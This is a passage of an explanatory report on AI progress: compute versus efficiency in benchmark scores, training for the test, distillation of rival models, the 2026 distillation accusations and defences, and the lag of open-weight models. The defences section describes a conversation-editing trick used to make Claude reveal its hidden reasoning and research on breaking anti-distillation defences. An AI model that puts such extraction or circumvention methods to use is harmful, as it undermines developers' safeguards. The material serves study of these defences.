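Here c is the training compute and Y is the log-odds of the score y, or ln(y/(1 − y)). The slope β measures how much additional compute helps. Models are grouped into three release periods, and the period effect δ is the same for all models in a period, so it represents progress that developers share. The developer effect ν is the same for all of one developer's models, and Mertens and colleagues treat it as the "secret sauce". The remainder, ε, is specific to the individual model.

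Ten large developers, which made 122 of the models, each have their own effect. The other developers are in three groups, divided by the average compute of their models. The group with the least compute is the baseline, with an effect of zero.

The estimated slope is 0.789, so ten times as much compute would take a model from a score of 50 per cent to 69 per cent. The slope also makes it possible to express the other effects as compute. An effect δ is worth a multiplication of compute by M if β × log₁₀(Mc) = β × log₁₀(c) + δ, which gives

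M = 10^(δ/β).

The effect of the last period, July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692 relative to the first, which ended in September 2023. Since 0.692 ÷ 0.789 = 0.877 and 10^0.877 is about 7.5, a developer in the first period needed about 7.5 times as much compute to reach a given score as one in the last period. Microsoft's effect is 1.407, which makes its compute about 60 times as effective as a small developer's.

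| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Implied compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |

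Nvidia and Microsoft rank highest, based on models whose weights anyone can download. The effects of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not statistically distinguishable from zero. With the slope fixed at 0.789, the 95 per cent range for OpenAI's efficiency runs from a fifth of a small developer's efficiency to about 550 times it.

The factors for Nvidia and Microsoft are also less precise than their small standard errors suggest. Mertens and colleagues grouped the errors by developer, which tends to understate the uncertainty of an effect that belongs to only one group. Converting the effects to compute adds more uncertainty, because the slope has a standard error of 0.192. With the effect unchanged, a slope one standard error lower raises Microsoft's factor to about 230, and a slope one standard error higher reduces it to 27.

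Compute explains 32 per cent of the variation in performance across all 809 models and 45 per cent among models from the ten large developers. Depending on the sample, developer effects explain 14 to 34 per cent and shared progress explains 3 to 10 per cent. Differences between individual models account for the rest, which is between a third and almost half of the variation. Even after allowing for release period, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency within its developer's range is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

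As that last figure shows, models from one company can differ enormously by this measure, even though its teams can generally use each other's methods. Some models are specialised for code or mathematics, some are experiments, and some turned out badly. A large gap between two companies could have the same causes, so it doesn't prove that either is keeping methods secret.

### Compute at the frontier, efficiency below it

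Mertens and colleagues used the equation to explain two changes. The best score rose from 30.2 per cent for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 84.6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The compute that a large developer needed to score at least 15 per cent fell from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan-UL2 to 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B.

| Contribution to the change in log-odds | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
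|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, which by this calculation was more than enough to produce the whole improvement. Compute accounts for 77 per cent of Llama 2's performance and 88 per cent of GPT-4.5's, hence the paper's headline figure of 80 to 90 per cent. The compute required for the modest score fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developer effects contributed about equally. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, the fall was nearly 8,000-fold, but they don't break that figure down.

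The frontier result depends on compute figures that are partly guesses. OpenAI has never disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute, and the study uses an outside estimate of about 4e27 FLOP. That is four times Our World in Data's highest estimate for any model, including the much later GPT-6 Astra. Using Our World in Data's figure instead would reduce compute's contribution only from 2.9 to 2.4, so an error of that size would not overturn the result on its own.

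A second, more serious problem is that Mertens and colleagues apparently overstate DeepSeek-V3's training compute 18-fold. When they repeated the analysis without outside estimates, V3 became the best model, with a score of 73.2 per cent. They put its compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the formula gives for all 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. But V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with only 37 billion active parameters, so training it took about 3.3e24 FLOP.

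With the lower figure, DeepSeek-V3 took only about four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B. At the study's slope, that extra compute explains roughly a quarter of the improvement between them, though correcting every mixture-of-experts model in the data would change the slope. This rough estimate suggests that the best open-weight model improved mainly through efficiency. The same error makes DeepSeek look less efficient than it is, so its factor of 2.3 is probably much too low.

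The slope is also lower among large models, at 0.467 for the more compute-intensive half of the ten developers' models. At that slope, the 5,000-fold growth in compute explains 1.7 of the 2.5 points gained at the frontier, and the formula for M gives a shared gain of about 51-fold instead of 7.5-fold. These estimates are based on only 61 models. Compute clearly mattered a great deal at the frontier, but the estimate of 80 to 90 per cent is too precise.

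### The missing compute behind Minitron

The 50-fold fall needs to be interpreted differently because Nvidia made Minitron from a larger model instead of training it from scratch. Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*. They started with Nemotron-4 15B, a model with 15.6 billion parameters that Nvidia had already trained on 8 trillion tokens. They used 1,024 sample texts to measure how strongly each part of the network responded, and removed the parts that responded least. They then trained the smaller network on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original's predictions.

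The study's figure for Minitron, 2.4e21 FLOP, leaves out the training of the original model it was pruned from. The figure matches what the usual formula gives for 4.2 billion parameters and 94 billion tokens. Training the original model took about 7.5e23 FLOP, six times as much as Flan-UL2, and Minitron could not have reached its score without it. In one of Nvidia's tests, pruned models with about 8 billion parameters reached errors between 2.05 and 2.16 after training on 1.8 billion tokens, while a model of that size trained from random weights on the same amount of text had an error of 3.95.

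Muralidharan and colleagues at Nvidia estimate a saving far smaller than 50-fold for a whole family of models. They calculate that pruning cut the compute needed to produce three models, with 15, 8 and 4 billion parameters, by a factor of 1.8. The 50-fold saving is available to a developer that already has a suitable large model, but not to a university that trains from random weights.

### What Microsoft knew, and what it had

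Similarly, part of Microsoft's apparent efficiency comes from OpenAI's training. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), the earlier models in Microsoft's Phi family "largely *distill*" the capabilities of GPT-4, but the compute figure for a Phi model excludes the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

Distillation can't fully explain Phi-4's performance, because the 14-billion-parameter model answers science and mathematics questions better than its teacher, GPT-4. Abdin and colleagues changed the architecture very little from the previous version. They credit the improvement to better data, including large amounts of synthetic text, the order in which the model saw the data, and new post-training methods.

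Neither of the two largest developer effects seems to come from a well-kept secret. Nvidia published its pruning method with example code, and Microsoft described its general approach. But a competitor could read both reports and still lack a strong model to prune or a good synthetic dataset. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also argues that the data companies buy must be improving their models, since they spend billions of dollars a year on material written by human experts.

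Hugging Face's leaderboard lists many adapted versions of the same models, and 770 of its entries go back to only 211 base models. Many of the small developers in the study's baseline therefore probably fine-tuned a model that a large company had trained. Comparing Microsoft with this group is partly a comparison between a company's finished product and amateurs' modifications of other companies' products, so it is weak evidence about who knows how to train a model from scratch.

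### Better models or better test-takers

Developers can also raise a model's benchmark score by training it on more questions of the same kind, even without leaking the benchmark's answers. They may add exercises in the same format to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured how much training for benchmark tasks affects comparisons between models. They compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, trained before and after November 2023. At equal compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics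 problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the gap was half a point on each test and no longer statistically significant.

Another experiment showed that the newer models had become better at multiple choice but had not necessarily gained more knowledge. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the usual procedure checks which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. Old and new models did equally well under this procedure, but the newer models led by 11 to 12 points when the researchers listed the answers as options A to D, as in MMLU.

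This matters for the 7.5-fold shared gain because almost all of it appeared between the first period and the second, which began in October 2023, a month before Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' dividing line. There was no further gain in the third period, when the period effect was 0.692, compared with 0.702 in the second. On MMLU-Pro, giving older and newer models the same practice reduced the newer models' lead from 3.6 points to 2.4, which was still significant. The practice questions mostly had four options, whereas MMLU-Pro has ten. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6. Familiarity with the format may therefore account for a third to two thirds of the apparent progress on this test.

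Developer effects may be inflated in the same way. Before the extra practice, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models seemed clearly better than Llama 2 and EleutherAI's Pythia models at equal compute. Afterwards, all three families performed nearly the same at equal compute. The sample contained no models from Microsoft or Nvidia, the developers with the two largest effects, so it can't show how much of those effects would remain.

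Extra practice is also an imperfect correction. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) notes that the results can depend heavily on the practice data, particularly for reasoning tasks. For example, MMLU's official training set concentrates on reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge. Practice may also teach older models something useful beyond the format, in which case the correction removes real progress too.

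### An overlapping check

Nobody seems to have repeated the estimates of developer effects with independent data. The closest comparison is with the upper limits on scores that Zhang and colleagues estimated, partly from the same leaderboard results. Their limit is the score that only 2 per cent of models exceed at a given level of compute. For MMLU-Pro, the limit hardly moved between the first half of 2024 and March 2025, which agrees with the flat period effect in the study by Mertens and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues' earliest period runs to June 2024, so the comparison can't confirm the earlier jump.

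Both studies found a different pattern in mathematics. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, Mertens and colleagues found an 11-fold shared gain and a 186-fold difference in efficiency between models at the 90th and 10th percentiles. Zhang and colleagues, who included models released up to March 2026, estimated that the best score a model with 13 billion parameters could attain rose from 3 to 94 per cent on those problems and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro.

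These were mostly open-weight models, so whatever raised the mathematics scores had reached open developers. Among the newest models, though, the upper limit of mathematics scores rose mainly for those trained with a lot of compute, with little sign of improvement for those trained with less. General knowledge still depends heavily on scale.

### How long an advantage lasts

Mertens and colleagues conclude that because part of the efficiency gain is proprietary, technology diffusion "may be slower than often assumed". They estimate a single effect for each developer over the whole two and a half years, so they can show that developers differ but not how long any one advantage lasts.

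Suppose one company finds a method every six months that doubles its efficiency, and each method reaches all its competitors six months later. The company is always ahead by a factor of two. Another company finds one such method and keeps it secret for the entire period, so it has the same lead. The regression gives both companies the same effect, although diffusion takes six months in one case and never happens in the other. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to track each developer's effect over time, but Mertens and colleagues had too few models per developer.

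The shared gain is 7.5-fold across all developers but only about 2.2-fold among the ten large ones, where it is not statistically significant. This difference points towards diffusion, since small developers may have been catching up with methods that the large ones already used. They may also have been fine-tuning better base models as these became available, which would spread capability without spreading the methods.

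The data also do not show that closed labs are more efficient than open-weight developers. OpenAI's estimated advantage over Alibaba is a factor of 1.5, which is much smaller than the uncertainty. Outside estimates may overstate OpenAI's compute, as the figure for GPT-4.5 suggests. If so, they understate its efficiency, and its true advantage could be much larger.

The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because it has no data on the compute they use while answering. Its main estimates therefore don't reflect the rapid spread of reasoning from o1 to DeepSeek-R1. When the ten models are included, progress at the frontier appears to depend less on training compute, though compute remains the largest factor.

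## Gaining a capability without learning the method

To distil a rival's model, called the teacher, a developer sends it questions and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. The developer then discards the poor answers and trains a weaker model, called the student, to reproduce the rest.

*PassNet* (2026), a project on using language models to write rules that speed up neural-network code, is a small example. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempt each of 4,476 tasks twice and discarded low-scoring attempts, which left 3,899 records of its work. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba on these records. Its score rose from 0.139 to 0.371, compared with 0.410 for a frontier model. Training on fewer than 4,000 examples closed about 86 per cent of the gap, though only on this narrow task.

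The training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁),

where x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability the student gives that token. The loss falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. Epoch AI points out that distillation originally meant something stricter, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Nvidia could do this for Minitron because it owned the teacher, but a customer who receives only text cannot.

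A teacher model's answers reveal almost nothing about its architecture, training data or rewards. Suppose a frontier developer has a secret method that makes its compute four times as effective. A rival that distils the resulting model gains some of its capability, but would still need four times the developer's compute to train such a model without a teacher. The measured lag between them would shrink even though the method had not spread.

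### What small models learned from DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented case is DeepSeek's own. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples while training R1. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), about 600,000 were reasoning problems, and the rest covered writing, role-playing and other general tasks. DeepSeek used the same examples to train Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and released the trained models. Epoch AI classes this as distillation in the strict sense, but *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes it as fine-tuning on a set of examples, which requires only the text.

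The table shows the scores of the students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. GPQA is a set of multiple-choice science questions at graduate level.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
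| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept 86 per cent of its teacher's score on MATH but only 47 per cent of its teacher's score on GPQA, where guessing would get 25 per cent of answers right. A small model can apparently learn to work through familiar kinds of mathematics problem, but has less room for the scientific knowledge that GPQA requires.

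The examples averaged about 5,000 tokens each and totaled about 4 billion. By the usual rule of thumb, one pass through them with the 32-billion-parameter model takes about 7.7e20 FLOP. Eight H100s could do this in about three days, and it is roughly one five-thousandth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for R1. The figure leaves out Alibaba's training of the Qwen model and DeepSeek's work to produce the examples, which together took far more compute.

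DeepSeek also applied its reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter model, and the distilled models did better. This fits the earlier point that a model learns little from trial and error if it rarely finds a correct answer, since a teacher gives the distilled models correct answers from the start.

### How much compute a teacher saves

Epoch AI estimates from the R1 results that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed to reach a given score several-fold on GPQA and by orders of magnitude on MATH. This large difference suggests that neither figure would hold for a model's abilities in general.

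There is little broader evidence on how much distillation helps. Ai2's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats this saving as an upper bound on the effect of distillation, because Ai2 also changed other parts of training. OpenAI's "mini" models run so fast that they probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, although GPT-5-mini does much worse on some benchmarks.

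These examples measure different things because one concerns training data and the other model size. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed for broad capability several-fold, but not tenfold. A threefold saving would shrink a tenfold compute gap to about 3.3-fold, and a fivefold saving would shrink it to twofold. A university with a thousandth of a frontier developer's compute would still be behind by a factor of 200 after a fivefold saving.

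Distillation favours the follower more than a published method does, because the developer of the strongest model has no better model to learn from. That developer can only distil its own models into smaller ones, as frontier developers routinely do to offer customers cheaper versions.

### The accusations of 2026

Anyone could distil R1 because DeepSeek had released its weights. The weights of closed models are not public, and complaints about DeepSeek's use of these models go back at least to 2024. Microsoft researchers that year saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security.

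Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies used resellers that spread the traffic across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported further campaigns by seven Chinese labs and gave counts for five of them.

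| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu | – | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 in 20 days |

Most of the campaigns targeted coding, using software tools, and long tasks that a model carries out by itself. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which would produce training examples like those used to train R1's students. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. According to the September account, Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed their own customers'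 requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved Claude's answers.

Some companies did more than copy Claude's answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade responses and used the grades as rewards for reinforcement learning. Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and to research model architectures. A company that does this doesn't learn Anthropic's methods, but it gets help developing its own.

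Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it competes with these companies and argues that their campaigns strengthen the case for export controls. But OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

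### Replies from China and action in Washington

None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story. In a June letter, Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare. Alibaba did not answer a request for comment from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). The article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who called distillation a standard technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic's September report included SenseTime among the seven labs.

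In April, the White House issued a memo accusing China of "industrial-scale" distillation campaigns. The State Department then sent its diplomats a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and instructed them to raise the matter with other governments, according to TechRadar. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that added Alibaba, Zhipu and StepFun. The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

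China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless the next day and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate but objects to fake accounts and unauthorised copying, which the ministry's argument does not address.

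### Can a company stop others from distilling its model?

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is the most valuable thing to copy, so companies now hide it or show only a summary. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* ("Anthropic announces progress against distillation"), reports that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent.

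Anthropic has also stopped new accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common trick for making Claude reveal its reasoning, and has trained classifiers to block attempts to extract that reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the new measures had reduced distillers' data collection by around 90 to 99 per cent. By 许's account, the company gave up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of traffic.

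A 99 per cent cut in exchanges may still leave enough to train a student model. Such a cut would reduce Alibaba's 151 million exchanges to about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train R1's students. The comparison is rough because exchanges vary in length and quality, but a student's capability need not fall in proportion to the data.

Developers can also get more out of the data they have. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, tested students that favour the most useful answers instead of learning equally from all of them. An answer's weight in training is proportional to

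exp(η × v),

where v estimates how much learning from that answer would improve the student on the target task, and η sets how strongly the student favours useful answers. Against leading defences that alter a teacher's answers to make them harder to learn from, this raised students' accuracy in mathematics by roughly 50 per cent relative to equal weighting. Students also learned something from commercial models' summaries. The defences are expensive for the teacher's owner too. The best existing one took 2.9 times as long to generate answers to school mathematics problems, and a cheaper one that Allouah and colleagues designed took 1.6 times as long.

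Researchers usually test defences immediately after distillation, but a real developer would continue training. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) show in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences that seem effective at first fail after the student is trained with reinforcement learning. They reconstructed approximate reasoning from data that is easy to obtain from current services, and after reinforcement learning it had improved students as much as the full hidden reasoning would have. The 8.6-point advantage of full reasoning over summaries in Anthropic's test could therefore shrink with further training.

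A distiller can also switch to a teacher with weaker protection. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to extract cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable and turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model.

### What a student still lacks

Distilled models often do worse outside the areas their developers chose to copy. OpenAI's mini models, for example, are weaker on questions that depend on recalling facts. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad capabilities. A developer can also choose teacher answers to questions that resemble those in benchmarks, which raises scores more than general ability.

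A teacher model's answers are also a poor substitute for practice on long tasks. A model that writes software has to recover from its own mistakes, which the teacher's examples may not contain. Epoch AI cites Lambert's argument that broad reasoning ability usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, so a developer with little compute still has to build training environments and pay for many attempts.

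A developer that distils a rival's model also depends on the rival's next release, and the rival can keep its strongest model private. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5, which the general public can't use. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A company that loses access to the teacher model keeps the model it has already trained, but has to make further progress by other means.

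### How much of the catching up is distillation?

Nobody has measured well how much Chinese labs' models have gained from distillation. Anthropic says the labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but its counts of exchanges don't show how much better the labs' models became. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the same point about distillation's role in China's AI industry as a whole.

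Even the amount of data is uncertain. The joint advisory refers to billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Lambert suggested about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would put Alibaba's share alone at 1.5 trillion tokens. At that length, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would come to about 1.5 billion tokens, less than half the amount used to train the models distilled from R1.

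Researchers can sometimes detect distillation after the fact. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) compares a model's responses with those of possible teachers, using 13 public series of training checkpoints. In all 68 measurements made after distillation, the responses had moved towards those of the known teacher, even where developers had since trained the model further. But resemblance to a teacher doesn't measure how many benchmark points the student gained from it.

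To measure the effect of distillation, a company would have to train the same model twice, once with the teacher's answers and once without. The closest natural comparison is ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, which reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). But ByteDance also differs from the accused companies in money, chips and staff, so comparing its models with theirs can't isolate that effect.

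## How far behind open models are

Almost every time a company releases an open model, people argue about how many months it is behind the best closed ones. Florian Brand of Prime Intellect complained on Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter and podcast, that one side picks a benchmark that puts the new model at the frontier and the other picks one that puts it a year behind. Estimates for 2026 range from about two months to ten. Part of this range comes from the choice of test, and the rest from different ways of counting.

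### When the clock starts and stops

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. When an open model's weights are released, Raschka counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed and Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model.

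Counted this way, the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out, in a release planned for 27 July. If no other open model beat it before 4 November, the lag rose to 195 days and then dropped to 64 with Moonshot's newer model. The average over those 100 days would be 145 days, well above the lag of either model at release. Studies that average over time therefore report longer lags than studies that measure only on release days.

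Companies also tend to launch a model before they release its weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026), so counting from the launch would cut its lag to 84 days. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work (Abdullahi, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Customers can use such a model at launch, but researchers who want to modify it have to wait for the weights.

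The measured lag also depends on which closed model's release it is counted from. Amazon released the open-weight model Ergo on 1 December 2026, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 became the first closed model to reach Ergo's score. Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, also puts Ergo about six months behind, and names GPT-5.5 as the frontier model before that. If GPT-5.5 is the last frontier model that Ergo beats, counting from its release on 23 April gives a lag of 222 days instead of 175.

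### What counts as catching up

Epoch AI calculated its average lag of four months from the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it redrew the benchmark results at random many times and recalculated the scores. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model beat the closed one in at least 5 per cent of these redraws. If Epoch AI had instead required the open model to score higher, the average would have been six months.

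The average difference in score was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At that pace, an 8-point gap corresponds to about eight months, twice the figure people usually quote. The lenient rule for catching up explains part of the discrepancy. Most of the rest arises because closed models improve in jumps, and an open model that scores between two successive closed models counts as level with the frontier until the better one's release.

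In an earlier study, Epoch AI found an average lag of 3.5 months between January 2023 and October 2025, which it reported as about three. It measured how long open models took to reach each level of the index, then averaged over levels instead of days. It counted DeepSeek-V2 as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 against 126. At times the gap closed completely. Epoch AI rated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B equal to the best closed model from its release in July 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Raschka, who does not allow for statistical error, puts the same model 71 days behind at release.

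The rise in the estimated lag from three months to four is weak evidence that open models have fallen further behind. The two studies used different averages, and the earlier study's 90% confidence interval, 1.1 to 5.3 months, includes four.

### Why private tests show a larger gap

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as closed models released two months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which tracks open models on another Artificial Analysis index, puts V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, the smallest lag it records.

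CAISI chose its nine benchmarks before seeing the results, whereas DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from educational testing. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and fits them so that the probability of success is

pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI grouped the tests into five subject areas and gave each area equal weight. On this scale, V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were more than 12 times V4 Pro's.

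The individual results suggest why private tests give longer lags.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | public | 90% | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | public | 73% | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber security) | public | 32% | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | private | 41% | 44% | 60% | 78% |
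| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | mostly private | – | 46% | 63% | 79% |

DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, and 34 points behind on PortBench, a private one. The gap may be wider on PortBench because it seems to separate strong models from weaker ones better, as does the public cyber security test. GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, scored almost the same as V4 Pro on both software tests. If DeepSeek had trained V4 Pro unusually hard for SWE-Bench Verified, the model should have beaten GPT-5.4 mini by more there than on PortBench. But OpenAI may have tuned its small model for public tests too, so this comparison doesn't rule out such training.

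A broader comparison, from the spring of 2026, used eight private and nine public benchmarks. It measured how long after the first closed model crossed each score threshold the first open model did. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 on the public ones. Many benchmarks lacked scores for some important models, so the researchers had to determine which crossings were real. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of these judgements, and the researchers overruled some.

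Training for the test probably explains part of the difference, and it also exaggerates how much newer models have improved. Epoch AI suspects that open developers do more of it and warns that its four-month figure may therefore be too low. Closed labs also have more business customers, whose use of the models shows where the models fail on unfamiliar work.

Other factors could make the gap on private tests look larger than it is. Evaluators often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions away from Chinese developers, and those companies' setups can make a model perform worse without the evaluator noticing. Some closed developers have also had access to parts of supposedly private tests. Poor hosting can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips under its own control and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. But settings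 can still affect scores. When CAISI later tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a special prompt from the developer.

For work that does not resemble a public benchmark, six to ten months is a better estimate than four. The lag varies by task. Interconnects argues against averaging benchmarks, because an average can hide one very different result. It predicts that open models will stay close in coding, where public code is plentiful and computers can check the answers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 came first in a public vote on website code but trailed Claude Fable 5 by 92 Elo points in professional office work. On the usual Elo scale, judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 63 per cent of the time.

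### Cyber security and long tasks

Governments follow the lag in cyber security because it is the time defenders have before anyone can download a model with a given attacking skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, one of the two, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months before it. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before it.

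AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. AISI's range of four to seven months for the lag is shorter than the six to ten months it measured for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills matched those of a four-month-old closed model. GLM-5.2's general abilities matched those of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

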